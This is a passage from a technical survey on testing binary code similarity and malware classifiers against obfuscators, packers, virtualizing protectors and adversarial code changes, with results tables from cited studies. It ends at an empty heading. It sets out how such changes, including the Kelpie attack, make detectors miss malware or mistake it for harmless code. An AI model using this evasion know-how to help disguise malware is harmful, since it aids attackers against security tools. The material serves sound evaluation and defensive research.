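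Tests on a new source language can also give the model information that an analyst with a stripped binary would not have. *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries* (2026) found this problem in its own earlier test for Dart, a language used for mobile apps. The test had given the model each function's signature, which includes its argument and return types. A test should either withhold signatures or report separate scores with and without them.

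## Testing against code obfuscators

Obfuscators make code harder to follow without changing what it does. Software companies use them to protect algorithms and keys, and malware authors use them to avoid detection.

Studies repeatedly use three free obfuscators. Obfuscator-LLVM (OLLVM) rewrites a program's intermediate representation while Clang compiles it. Hikari is a modified version of OLLVM that is no longer maintained. Tigress rewrites C source code before compilation.

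### Three obfuscations of one loop

At O0, four edges connect the four blocks of `motion`: setup to test, test to loop body, test to exit, and loop body back to test.

Control-flow flattening numbers the blocks and adds a variable that decides which one runs next. Written as C, the flattened function looks like this:

```c
int sum = 0, i = 0, next = 1;
while (1) {
    switch (next) {
    case 1: next = (i < n) ? 2 : 3; break;
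    case 2: sum += arr[i] + foo * (bar + 3); i++; next = 1; break;
    case 3: return sum;
    }
}
```

The `switch` is the dispatcher. For a one-element array, the program still runs the test, the body, the test again and the exit (blocks 1, 2, 1 and 3). But setup, test and body now all lead to the dispatcher, which can jump to the test, the body or the exit. The graph has five blocks and six edges, and none of the original four edges remains. The order of execution depends on the values of `next`, which the control-flow graph does not contain.

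Bogus control flow adds branches that the program never takes. OLLVM copies a block, adds junk instructions to the copy, and puts a condition in front that always selects the original. For example, the condition can test whether *x*(*x* + 1) is even, which is true for every whole number *x*. A condition like this is called an opaque predicate because its result is fixed but hard for an analysis tool to work out. In a simple version applied only to the loop body, the fake copy leads back to the real body, so the graph gains two blocks and three edges.

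Instruction substitution leaves the graph alone and replaces simple operations with longer equivalents. Some of these are mixed Boolean-arithmetic, which combines ordinary arithmetic with operations on individual bits. Tigress' *Encode Arithmetic*, a page of the tool's documentation, lists several ways to write an addition, including this one:

*x* + *y* = (*x* XOR *y*) + 2(*x* AND *y*)

XOR adds the binary digits without carrying. AND finds the places where both digits are 1, and doubling moves those carries one place left. In binary, 5 is 101 and 3 is 011. XOR gives 110, or 6, and AND gives 001, or 1, so the result is 6 + 2 × 1 = 8. Replacing the addition to `sum` with this identity turns one operation into four.

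| Version of `motion` | Blocks | Edges | What changes for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 4 | |
| Flattening | 5 | 6 | Mostly the edges |
| Bogus control flow, loop body only | 6 | 7 | Blocks, edges and instruction counts |
| Substitution, one addition | 4 | 4 | Instruction names, counts and length |
| All three | 7 | 10 | All of the above |

These are minimum counts. A dispatcher built as a chain of comparisons, for example, has a block for each comparison.

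Flattening and bogus control flow should most affect models that use the control-flow graph, while substitution should most affect models that use instructions. In pseudocode, flattening tends to appear as a loop around a `switch`, and substitution as longer expressions. Bogus control flow affects execution data less because the fake code never runs. In *A Comparative Study on the Accuracy and the Speed*, da Silva, Castrillon and Pereira (2025) found that a classifier using execution data was twice as accurate on obfuscated programs as one using only the static code. They attribute the difference to the dead code that the first classifier avoids.

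*ORCAS* uses dominance instead of the graph's edges. One block dominates another if every path from the start of the function to the second block passes through the first. In `motion`, the test dominates the loop body. This remains true after bogus control flow is added but not after flattening, because the flattened graph shows a direct jump from the dispatcher to the body. Dominance is only somewhat more stable than the edges. For functions with more than 150 blocks, turning the original control-flow graph into the obfuscated one took 1,084 edits on average, against 828 for the dominance tree.

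### Missed matches

In *Fool Me If You Can*, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how often such changes make a model miss a true match. They made 9,565 altered variants of 620 binaries from 12 packages and tested six models: Gemini, Asm2Vec, SAFE, Trex, Genius (an older graph model), and BinShot (a transformer that reads a function's instructions in sequence). The two functions in each true pair differed only in the alteration. Recall here is the share of true pairs that the model accepted as similar.

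| Model | No obfuscation | Substitution | Bogus control flow | Flattening | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genius | 0.952 | 0.950 | 0.589 | 0.279 | 0.272 |
| Gemini | 0.905 | 0.904 | 0.577 | 0.294 | 0.183 |
| Asm2Vec | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.675 | 0.595 | 0.393 |

Control-flow flattening cut Genius's recall by 0.67, as expected for a model that depends on the control-flow graph. BinShot, which does not use the graph, still performed well on code obfuscated with OLLVM.

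Substitution made almost no difference to these three models. This could mean that the models are robust, or that the compiler simplified the longer expressions that substitution introduces. In *Identifying Obfuscated Code through Graph-Based Semantic Analysis of Binary Code*, Cohen, David and colleagues (2025) found that compiler optimization left many OLLVM variants identical to the original functions.

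Uhm and colleagues also made changes that add little or no code. Block reordering moves a function's blocks to new positions in the file and adjusts the jumps to match. In-place changes swap registers, reorder instructions within a block and replace instructions with equivalent ones. The table gives recall before and after each change.

| Model | Block reordering | In-place changes |
|---|---|---|
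| Genius | 0.952 → 0.907 | 0.943 → 0.564 |
| Gemini | 0.905 → 0.857 | 0.886 → 0.554 |
| Asm2Vec | 0.698 → 0.687 | 0.819 → 0.733 |
| SAFE | 0.762 → 0.695 | 0.782 → 0.509 |
| Trex | 0.897 → 0.861 | 0.905 → 0.831 |
| BinShot | 0.972 → 0.036 | 0.953 → 0.271 |

Reordering keeps the graph intact, so Genius and Gemini lost only about 0.05. BinShot reads the instructions in stored order and missed nearly every match. Flattening rewires the jumps but can leave much of the original code in its old order, which may be why BinShot withstood it. Instruction order can't be the whole explanation, because SAFE also reads a sequence and lost only 0.07. The in-place results are harder to explain, because none of those changes alters the graph, yet Genius lost 0.38.

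Recall fell sharply for Asm2Vec, SAFE and BinShot when instructions that run but cancel each other out were inserted at the start of a function. These instructions hardly affected the two graph models, Genius and Gemini, because they change only the first block. Unreachable code inserted in the same place did lower the graph models' scores, because the jump over it adds a block. Asm2Vec's score fell least with unreachable code, probably because its random walks through the graph never reach it.

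### Why there is no single ranking

BinShot was the weakest of the six models under block reordering and one of the strongest under OLLVM, while Genius and Gemini showed the opposite pattern. An average over all the variants would mostly reflect the tester's choice of alterations. Inserted code accounts for 6,040 of the 9,565 variants, so the average would favor models that are robust to it.

Studies also report conflicting results for the same model. *ORCAS* reports the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds. This test has 100 wrong pairs for each correct one, so random guessing would score about 0.01.

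| Model | Substitution | Bogus control flow | Flattening | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asm2Vec | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gemini | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| jTrans | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| GMN | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| HermesSim | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| ORCAS | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Asm2Vec lost the least recall of the three models in Uhm and colleagues' OLLVM table, but in *ORCAS* it does no better than guessing on flattened code. The far larger share of wrong pairs in *ORCAS* probably explains part of the difference. *ORCAS* also has no unobfuscated baseline, so its scores can't be used to measure how much each model lost to obfuscation.

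ORCAS's lead over HermesSim is largest when all three obfuscations are combined. The paper reports this lead as 12.1%, but the average scores, 0.865 and 0.764, differ by 10.1 points. Dominance accounts for only part of the lead, since removing it from the model lowered the score by 4.0 points on the combined obfuscations and by less than 2 on each one alone.

Losses look smaller in EXHIB, where Fan and colleagues trained every learned model except Trex on obfuscated code. HermesSim had perfect AUC and recall@1, but no other model's recall@1 was above 0.46.

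Part of the test was too easy, which makes the perfect score less impressive. On the functions obfuscated with Tigress, nearly every model had an AUC of 0.98 or more, and even FCatalog, the byte hash, had 1.00. Those functions can't have changed much at the byte level, so success on them is no evidence of robustness. On the functions obfuscated with OLLVM and Hikari, FCatalog scored 0.81, while HermesSim still scored 1.00. This is good evidence that HermesSim can learn to handle those obfuscators when nothing else about the build changes, but it doesn't show how HermesSim would handle an obfuscator that wasn't in its training data.

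### Obfuscators absent from training

Asm2Vec (2019) and Trex, two early models with published obfuscation results, were trained on ordinary code and tested on OLLVM or a modified version of it. *A Semantics-Based Hybrid Approach on Binary Code Similarity Comparison* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) objected that Asm2Vec still relied on the form of the code rather than on what it does. Asm2Vec's scores in *ORCAS* support this criticism. As with compilers, a model that handles one family of obfuscators may have learned only the patterns specific to that family.

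In *On the Learnability, Robustness, and Adaptability of Deep Learning Models*, Uhm, Kwon and Koo (2025) trained one copy of BinShot on code obfuscated with OLLVM and another on code obfuscated with Tigress, then tested each copy on both kinds of code. The table shows recall.

| Obfuscation | Trained on OLLVM, tested on OLLVM | Trained on OLLVM, tested on Tigress | Trained on Tigress, tested on Tigress | Trained on Tigress, tested on OLLVM |
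|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.922 | 0.180 | 0.752 | 0.445 |
| Opaque predicates | 0.899 | 0.210 | 0.764 | 0.260 |
| Flattening | 0.866 | 0.212 | 0.780 | 0.352 |

OLLVM and Tigress offer similar obfuscations but implement them differently. For arithmetic, OLLVM tends to insert random constants, while Tigress uses more logical operators. Training on one tool's flattening evidently did little to help the model handle the other's.

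The OLLVM programs, however, were compiled with Clang and the Tigress programs with GCC, so each copy faced an unfamiliar compiler as well as an unfamiliar obfuscator. The original BinShot, which was trained without obfuscated code, did about as well on Tigress code as the copy trained on it. BinShot can therefore recognize Tigress code without training on it, and the OLLVM-trained copy's low scores must be partly due to its narrower training, perhaps to the lack of GCC code.

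The results also don't show whether the true matches would still rank first in a search. On Tigress code, the OLLVM-trained copy rejected most of the true matches, but it also rejected nearly all the wrong pairs, with a precision of at least 0.98. A lower threshold might have recovered many of the true matches. The reported AUCs can't settle this, because they equal the accuracy in every row. That happens when a tester computes AUC from yes-or-no answers instead of similarity scores.

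### Obfuscation across functions

Flattening, bogus control flow and substitution all work inside one function. *Khaos* (2023) presents an obfuscator that splits functions and merges pieces of different functions. It cut the accuracy of five binary diffing techniques to less than 19%, while slowing programs by less than 7%. *Binary Diffing via Library Signatures* (2026) defines binary diffing as deciding whether two binaries come from the same source code. It uses library signatures because recent studies found that statistical classifiers do poorly on deliberately transformed code.

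For a function-level test, splitting and merging create the same labeling problem as inlining.

### Detecting obfuscated functions

An analyst who knows which functions are obfuscated, and how, can choose a suitable model or deobfuscation tool for them. Because obfuscation slows a program down, developers often obfuscate only their most sensitive functions. Detecting these functions may therefore also show the analyst where to look first.

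Cohen and colleagues trained models to detect obfuscation, using five C projects obfuscated with OLLVM and Tigress. They report balanced accuracy, which is accuracy averaged over the classes. Random guessing scores 0.50 at deciding whether a function is obfuscated and 0.09 at identifying which of 11 types of obfuscation was used.

| Task | Method | New functions | New programs |
|---|---|---|---|
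| Obfuscated or not | Gradient boosting on instruction frequencies | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Obfuscated or not | Best graph network | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Type of obfuscation | Gradient boosting on instruction frequencies | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Type of obfuscation | Best graph network | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, nearly matched the graph networks on new functions from programs used in training. The graph networks did clearly better on new programs, but only when they were given detailed counts of the operations in each block. When given only the shape of the graph, no network scored above 0.61 at telling obfuscated functions from ordinary ones in new programs.

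Cohen and colleagues also tested a detector on two samples of XTunnel, malware from the hacking group APT28 that is known to contain many opaque predicates. Balanced accuracy was 0.73 and 0.71. When classifying the type of obfuscation, the detector often labeled opaque predicates as "arithmetic". Cohen and colleagues count these labels as valid because an opaque predicate contains obfuscated arithmetic, though an analyst choosing a tool might disagree.

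A detector with scores at this level would raise many false alarms in ordinary software. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 200 of them obfuscated, and the detector correctly classifies 77% of each kind. It finds 154 of the obfuscated functions but also flags 2,254 ordinary ones, so only about one in 16 flagged functions is obfuscated. The training data, by contrast, contained several obfuscated versions of each ordinary function.

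### Running the test

1. Build the plain and obfuscated versions from the same source, with the same compiler and optimization level. Tigress needs a program's source files merged into one, so the plain version should come from the merged file too, since merging can itself change what the compiler inlines.
2. Check that the obfuscation survived compilation. Quarkslab's *Obfuscation vs the Optimizer*, an article from a security company, lists ordinary LLVM passes that counteract flattening, bogus control flow and arithmetic obfuscation. Compare the instructions, blocks and edges of each pair, report the share of functions that changed, and score the unchanged ones separately. The obfuscated program should also still pass its own tests.
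3. Test each obfuscation alone, searching for plain functions in a pool of obfuscated ones. Obfuscate the wrong candidates in the same way, and run the same queries on an unobfuscated pool to measure the loss.
4. Test the obfuscations combined. HermesSim scored at least 0.88 on each one alone in *ORCAS*, but 0.76 on all three together.
5. Test with an obfuscator absent from every stage of training. Hikari is too close to OLLVM to count as new to a model trained on OLLVM. Use a compiler that the model knows, and include plain code from that compiler as a control, so that an unfamiliar compiler doesn't look like a failure against obfuscation. Then swap the two obfuscators and repeat.
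6. Obfuscate each program several times. These tools make random choices, so two runs with the same settings can produce different binaries, and Uhm, Kwon and Koo generated each of theirs only once.
7. Run a byte-matching method such as FCatalog on every test, to catch the ones that are too easy.

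## Handling packed and virtualized programs

Flattening scatters the blocks of `motion` but leaves the loop body in the file as machine code. Packers and virtualizing protectors remove that machine code. A packer compresses or encrypts the program and adds a short routine that restores it in memory at run time. A virtualizing protector translates chosen functions into bytecode for an invented processor and adds an interpreter to run it. A packed file contains little for a model to analyze besides the restoring routine, so the model may match two unrelated programs just because the same tool packed both.

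### One addition in a toy interpreter

Suppose a protector turns `r = x + y` into eight bytes, `10 00 10 01 20 30 02 FF`, and ships this interpreter with them:

```c
while (1) {
    switch (code[pos++]) {
    case 0x10: stack[top++] = var[code[pos++]]; break;      // push a variable
    case 0x20: top--; stack[top - 1] += stack[top]; break;  // add
    case 0x21: top--; stack[top - 1] -= stack[top]; break;  // subtract
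    case 0x30: var[code[pos++]] = stack[--top]; break;      // store
    case 0xFF: return;                                      // stop
    }
}
```

Each `case` is a handler, the code for one virtual instruction. With *x* = 5 and *y* = 3, the program runs like this:

| Position | Bytes | Handler | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `10 00` | Push variable 0, *x* | 5 |
| 2 | `10 01` | Push variable 1, *y* | 5, 3 |
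| 4 | `20` | Add | 8 |
| 5 | `30 02` | Store in variable 2, *r* | empty |
| 7 | `FF` | Stop | empty |

Changing the byte `20` to `21` makes the program subtract, but the interpreter's instructions and control-flow graph stay the same. A model that reads only the machine code must give both programs the same embedding. The protector can also renumber the virtual instructions, so the same function can have different bytecode in each build.

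Commercial protectors are far more elaborate. In *A Core-Structure-Based Automated Deobfuscation Tool for Commercial Virtualization Obfuscation Analysis*, Kim, Lee and Cho (2026) found that VMProtect ran 83 handlers for the same `r = x + y`. In *Chosen-Instruction Attack Against Commercial Code Virtualization Obfuscators*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2022) recorded the instructions executed in place of a single virtualized instruction. The traces averaged 5,758 instructions for VMProtect 3.5 and about 6.6 million for the heaviest option tested in an older version of Themida and its sister product, Code Virtualizer. Many of these protectors have no central loop to recognize, because each handler computes the address of the next one. Some also add decoy loops.

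Virtualization slows programs down and can break them. *VMHunt* (Xu, Ming and colleagues, 2018) reports that developers therefore seldom virtualize a whole program. An ordinary model may still be able to analyze the code that isn't virtualized, unless the developer has also packed the file.

### Recognizing packing

The usual first check is entropy, which measures how evenly a file uses the 256 possible byte values:

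*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of bytes with value *i*. Entropy is 0 when every byte is the same and 8 when all values are equally common. Compressed and encrypted data come close to 8. Many tools treat anything above 7.0 as packed, but *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2025) lists thresholds from 6.5 to 7.4.

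Measuring entropy over a whole file can miss packed data. If half of a file is random and the other half is zeros, its entropy is only 4.98. Measuring each section separately avoids this, but in the tests by Li, Ming and colleagues it raised false positives by as much as 818%. Ordinary programs also contain compressed pictures and other high-entropy data. Some packers encode their output to look less random, and the same paper cites a finding that over 30% of malware samples use such tricks to keep their entropy below 7.0.

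A short import table, the list of library functions a Windows program needs, is another clue that a program is packed. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) reports that most packers leave very little of this list. Signatures, byte patterns typical of a known packer, can also identify the packer. They miss new and customized packers, and PEiD, a popular signature scanner, misses about 30% of packed files.

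Combining the methods can still miss packed programs. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020), in *When Malware is Packin’ Heat*, used two systems that run the program, along with several signature tools. They inspected 20 malware samples that all of these checks had classified as unpacked, and found unpacking code in 18.

Newer detectors try to recognize the packed data itself. Pack-ALM, by Li, Ming and colleagues, disassembles everything in the file, including data, and learns to distinguish real instructions from the nonsensical ones that packed bytes produce. On more than 37,000 samples, it beat entropy and signature tools, including on packers absent from its training. *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* (2025) also reports good results on unseen packers, using images of the files. *PackHero* (2025) instead identifies the packer from the program's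 call graph. Knowing the packer can help an antivirus tool unpack the file without running it.

These detectors can miss virtualized functions because an interpreter is ordinary code. *Static Detection of Core Structures in Tigress Virtualization-Based Obfuscation* (2026) presents a method that finds the interpreter's dispatcher without running the program but does not yet determine what the bytecode does.

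Packing is also weak evidence of malice. In one security vendor's data, Aghakhani and colleagues found packing in 75% of malware and, at its peak, 50% of harmless software. If 100 of 10,000 programs are malicious, these rates mean that 75 malicious programs and 4,950 harmless ones are packed. A packed program then has about a 1.5% chance of being malicious, compared with 1% for any program.

### Unpacking and capturing memory

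The simplest packers, such as UPX, restore the whole program and then jump to it. An analyst can run the file in an isolated environment, wait for a jump into memory that the program has just written, and save a copy of that memory. For a known packer, a dedicated unpacker may recover the program without running the file. But Haq and Caballero note that malware often uses custom packers, for which no ready-made unpacker exists.

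Aghakhani and colleagues list four assumptions behind general-purpose unpackers: that the whole original program is in memory at some point, that it appears in the last layer of unpacking, that it runs separately from the unpacking code, and that everything happens in one process. Complex packers violate these assumptions. The most complex ones restore one fragment at a time, sometimes a single instruction, so no single memory snapshot contains the whole program. Other packers stop when they detect a debugger, or unpack only under certain conditions.

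Virtualized functions never turn back into ordinary machine code. Rolles (2009) pointed out in *Unpacking Virtualization Obfuscators* that a protected program need not return to an unprotected state at any point while it runs. Even a perfect memory capture therefore contains an interpreter and its bytecode.

A captured program may also lack code that never ran, or have broken links to library functions. A tester can measure how much these defects reduce a similarity model's accuracy by packing programs with known source code, unpacking them, and running the same queries on the originals and the captured copies. Functions missing from the capture should count as failures.

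### Classifiers that learn the packer

A malware classifier can skip unpacking and read the packed file directly. In 2020 Aghakhani and colleagues tested what such classifiers learn. They packed 50,724 Windows programs with each of nine packers, except where a packer could not handle a program, and trained random forests on features such as headers, imports, text strings and short byte sequences.

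| Training programs | Test programs | False alarms | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpacked harmless, packed malicious | The same kinds | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| Unpacked harmless, packed malicious | Packed harmless | 23.4% | not applicable |
| One packer for both classes | Same packer | 3.5–9.9% | 2.7–8.9% |
| Eight packers for both classes | Ninth packer | 5.2–83.1% | 2.0–4.5% |
| Nine packers for both classes | Packed programs collected in the wild | 7.3% | 41.8% |

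In another experiment, the researchers packed the harmless training programs with four packers and the malicious ones with the other five, then swapped the two groups of packers for the test programs. Accuracy never rose above 12.6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because the classifier had learned to label programs by their packer.

But the third row shows that many packers leave headers and resources readable. These differ between harmless and malicious programs, though they reveal little about behavior. This may be why static classifiers still detected malware protected with off-the-shelf packers in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification*.

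Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, returned to the 2020 data with newer classifiers. They trained on six mixes of programs, raising the share of harmless programs that were packed from none to all, and identified the most important features with a tool that approximates each classifier with a small decision tree. When no harmless programs were packed, the top feature was usually the text "QQSV", which is how a common sequence of compiled instructions looks when read as text. Packing hides this sequence. Once the mix included packed harmless programs, fragments of digital certificates became the most important features. Mohammed and Zhang judged that 85–90% of the top features were unrelated to malicious behavior.

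Balancing the packers removes one shortcut, but the classifier may learn another. The study is weaker evidence of how much this matters in practice, because it did not test the classifiers on unfamiliar packers and none of its six mixes included unpacked malware. On a second data set, EMBER, two of the three decision trees relied on a single feature. One feature is unlikely to explain a classifier with over 95% accuracy, so those trees may be poor approximations.

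A fair test of a malware classifier should use the same tools to pack malicious and harmless programs, hold out at least one packer from training, and report false alarms on packed harmless programs separately.

### Recovering virtualized code

*SoK: Automatic Deobfuscation of Virtualization-Protected Applications* (Kochberger, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) tested the available recovery tools against current protectors and concluded that automatic recovery was possible in specific scenarios but not yet reliable.

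Li, Jia and colleagues showed one reason why. They fed chosen instructions to four commercial protectors and studied the output. They put each chosen instruction between two "anchors", instructions that the protector cannot virtualize. The program has to leave the interpreter at each anchor, which marks where the relevant part of a huge trace begins and ends. This gave them 1,915 verified rules for how the protectors translate instructions, and a benchmark with known answers. The table shows how many instructions three older tools fully recovered, with and without help from the anchors.

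| Tool | VMProtect 3.5 | VMProtect 3.5, location given | Code Virtualizer | Code Virtualizer, location given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMHunt | 0 of 237 | 237 of 237 | 14 of 138 | 138 of 138 |
| generic-deobfuscator | 52 of 237 | 52 of 237 | 13 of 138 | 13 of 138 |
| Syntia | not tested | 4 of 72 | not tested | 0 of 72 |

VMHunt could simplify the virtualized code but could not locate it. Analysts cannot insert anchors into malware they did not write, so the lower scores are the realistic ones.

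VMPredator, by Kim, Lee and Cho, finds handlers by looking for instructions that write results to the interpreter's stack and registers. It then works out a formula for each handler and combines the formulas. On 20-instruction programs protected with VMProtect 3.5.1, it was exactly right in 1,048 of 1,051 cases, taking about three minutes each. It doesn't yet recover branches or loops.

Another problem with tools that work from a trace is that a trace contains only the path that ran. *Pushan* (Sudhir, Basque and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that prints "Correct!" only if a scrambled version of the input equals a certain number. Even without obfuscation, a constraint solver failed to find a suitable input in three hours. Without such an input, an analyst cannot record a trace of the successful path.

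Their tool, Pushan, emulates the code without an execution trace. It labels each block with its address and the current position in the bytecode. In the toy interpreter, the push handler would appear as separate blocks for positions 0 and 2. The program becomes a straight line of five steps, which simplifies to `r = x + y`. At a branch, Pushan lists the possible destinations without working out which input leads to each, so it can recover the "Correct!" path without solving the puzzle.

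Pushan fully analyzed and decompiled 988 of 1,000 programs virtualized with Tigress. Sudhir and colleagues compared it with an earlier tool, which recovered only 68 complete control-flow graphs. They also tested Pushan on 14 functions, each protected once with VMProtect and once with Themida. The recovered control-flow graph was identical to the original in 17 of the 28 cases. The lowest similarity was 47%, for a Themida-protected function from an image library.

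The Tigress result may not generalize to other programs, because all 1,000 test programs were randomly generated hash functions. *Decompilation of Virtual-Machine-Obfuscated Binaries with Binary Ninja* describes a prototype that decompiled Tigress-protected hash functions accurately but preserved the behavior of only 36% of basic algorithms. The commercial tests were also easier than real use, since Sudhir and colleagues turned off every protection except virtualization, used older versions of both products, and assumed any packing had already been removed.

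Some evidence comes from real targets. Pushan recovered a function from a VMProtect-protected file that had been on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, since 2018. The reverse engineers at back.engineering report recovering several critical functions from Themida-protected programs found in the wild. Both recoveries were partial, and neither gives a success rate for malware in general.

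### Which limits are fundamental

Aghakhani and colleagues also wrote a packer that encrypts the entire program. Their classifier still reached 72.7% accuracy, because the harmless files in the data set tended to be larger. After they removed file size and entropy and reselected features from balanced data, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. More training would not help, because strong encryption leaves no usable pattern in the bytes.

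This limit applies to pattern recognition, not to all static analysis. The packer stored its key in the file, so a tool that found the key could decrypt the program without running it. If the key comes from a remote server instead, no static tool can recover the code, because the file does not contain enough information.

Virtualization is different because a program that runs on its own must contain both the interpreter and the bytecode. A tool can tell the toy addition from the toy subtraction, but only if it reads the bytecode as well as the interpreter. The difficulties with fake loops, unfamiliar interpreters and long formulas are limitations of current tools.

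No existing method works on every program. *No Bit Left Behind* (2026) notes that recovering an exact control-flow graph statically is impossible in general, because a program can compute where to jump next. The paper's tool avoids the problem by treating every byte of the file as a possible jump target and translating them all. The resulting graph includes every path the program could take through the code in the file, along with many it never takes. This is enough to run the program on another processor, but an analyst or a similarity model would still have to find the real functions in the graph.

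## Testing against code written to mislead the model

OLLVM, Tigress and extreme inlining mislead similarity models only as a side effect, but an adversary can choose changes specifically to alter a model's output. Sauger and colleagues compared the two approaches on eight models. When they applied all three of OLLVM's obfuscations, the models often failed to recognize the functions but almost never mistook one for another function chosen at random. The researchers' attack, Kelpie, caused that mistake most of the time.

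### What the attacker knows and wants

*Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* (Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2023) sorts attackers by how much they know about the model. Sauger and colleagues add an attacker who cannot even query it.

| Threat model | What the attacker has | Where it might apply |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights | An open-source malware classifier |
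| Gray-box | Partial knowledge, such as which features the model reads | A model described in a paper but not released |
| Black-box with queries | The model's answers to any input | A cloud antivirus service |
| Black-box without queries | Nothing | A company's internal scanner |

An attacker without access to a model can also build an attack on a different one and hope that it transfers.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants the model to fail to recognize a function, for example to hide copied code from its owner. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to mistake the function for a specific other one, such as a harmless function on an approved list. Targeted attacks are harder, but *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) suggests that they may benefit the attacker more, since a system might trust malware that resembles an office application. The paper notes that nobody has yet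 confirmed this.

### Why code is harder to alter than an image

A single wrong bit can crash a program, so an attacker cannot slightly change every byte the way they could change every pixel of an image. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) requires the altered program to mean the same as the original, written as Sem(*x*) = Sem(*x*adv). Studies do not always enforce this, so an altered file may have a valid format but not run, or run but no longer do what it did before. Only a file that keeps its full behavior is a realistic attack. Even Uhm and colleagues, who designed their changes to preserve behavior, checked them on samples and did not formally verify them.

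Full knowledge of the model also helps an attacker less than it does with images. A white-box attacker can calculate which change to a function's features would most affect the score, but for `motion` that change might be 0.4 more multiplications and 1.7 fewer loads, which no program can implement. Capozzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature mapping problem. The attacker has to search for working programs that come close.

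An attacker who alters code has more freedom in one respect than one who alters images. A heavily altered image no longer fools a human viewer, but Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that a victim does not look at a program's bytes. The attacker can therefore make very large changes, which weakens any defence that assumes small ones.

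### Attacks that use the model's answers or internals

Capozzi and colleagues attacked three models by adding instructions that never run. The table shows the success rate of the best attack on each model.

| Model | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 53.9% | 36.6% |
| GMN | 93.8% | 59.7% |
| SAFE | 90.6% | 83.4% |

A targeted attack counted as a success if the altered function's similarity to its target passed a threshold. The altered function might still have matched its original, so these rates do not measure how often an attack both hid a function and passed it off as another.

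Uhm and colleagues attacked BinShot in a similar way. They picked ten target functions and altered thousands of unrelated functions, using BinShot's similarity scores as a guide, to make the model accept them as matches for a target. With at most 20 added instructions, the attack succeeded 61% to 98% of the time, depending on the target, and 79% on average. The paper's text gives only the 98% figure. With at most 40, the average was 97%. Successful attacks needed about 15 added instructions on average.

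The researchers then showed the altered functions to five models that the attack had not been built for. They report each model's accuracy, from which the share of false matches follows:

| Model | False matches, average | False matches, worst target |
|---|---|---|
| Genius | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| SAFE | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| Gemini | 3.9% | 23.6% |
| Asm2Vec | 10.3% | 44.3% |
| Trex | 14.1% | 31.7% |

Uhm and colleagues describe this as strong transfer, particularly to similar models. The attack had its highest average success rate on Trex, a transformer like BinShot, but still failed on about six in seven pairs there. Some of the false matches may be errors the models would have made anyway, because the results do not include their accuracy on the same pairs before the attack. The threat to these models therefore comes mainly from attackers who can query them directly.

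### An attack without queries

Kelpie gives a function the control-flow shape and instruction mix of a chosen target while preserving what the function does. It doesn't use the model being tested, but the attacker needs the source code of both functions. Sauger and colleagues made about 10,000 disguised functions this way.

The test favored the models because, as in the easy version of the optimization-level test, the repository contained each function's original, built with matching settings. All eight models still had an AUC below 0.5, from 0.42 for HermesSim down to 0.10 for Zeek. Each matching pair was a disguised function and its original, and each non-matching pair was a disguised function and its target, so an AUC below 0.5 means the models tended to score disguised functions as more similar to their targets than to their originals.

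Each attack has four possible outcomes, depending on which of the two functions the model accepts as a match. The counts are per 100 disguised functions.

| Outcome | Matches original | Matches target | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Yes | No | 9 | 4 (Asm2Vec, Trex) | 21 (GMN) |
| Confusion | Yes | Yes | 31 | 12 (Zeek) | 50 (Trex) |
| Evasion | No | No | 20 | 9 (Zeek) | 39 (GGSNN) |
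| Mimicry | No | Yes | 40 | 23 (HermesSim) | 74 (Zeek) |

Random guessing would produce about 25 cases of mimicry and 25 failures. The actual counts, 40 and nine, show that the attack steered the models toward the target rather than just confusing them.

How much harm this does depends on what the model is used for. An analyst searching for a known malicious function would miss it in the evasion and mimicry cases, which make up 60 out of 100. A tool that approves functions resembling harmless ones would make a mistake in the confusion and mimicry cases, which make up 71 out of 100.

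The same distinction matters when choosing a model for search. This table shows how often the original and the target appeared among the top ten results for a disguised function:

| Model | Original in top ten | Target in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Asm2Vec | 49% | 92% |
| GMN | 40% | 57% |
| jTrans | 34% | 69% |
| CLAP | 26% | 37% |
| Trex | 23% | 75% |
| GGSNN | 17% | 51% |
| HermesSim | 15% | 28% |
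| Zeek | 11% | 72% |

HermesSim was the hardest model to steer toward a target, and Sauger and colleagues call it the most resilient. But it failed to find the original more often than any model except Zeek. When only the optimization level was missing from the repository, it had found the original in its top ten results 82% of the time.

Neither part of the disguise works well alone. In the search test, mimicry averaged 10% when only the control-flow shape changed, 11% when only the instruction mix changed, and 42% when both did. Changing only the shape had little effect on HermesSim and Trex, which still ranked the original in the top ten at least 93% of the time. Changing only the instruction mix cut this to 48% for HermesSim and 57% for Trex.

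The attack works only if the target is complex enough to accommodate the disguised function's structure, although an attacker can choose a larger target or split the function. The functions in the main test made no system calls, but most malware needs them, and they might give a model another cue.

### Disguising a flaw as its own patch

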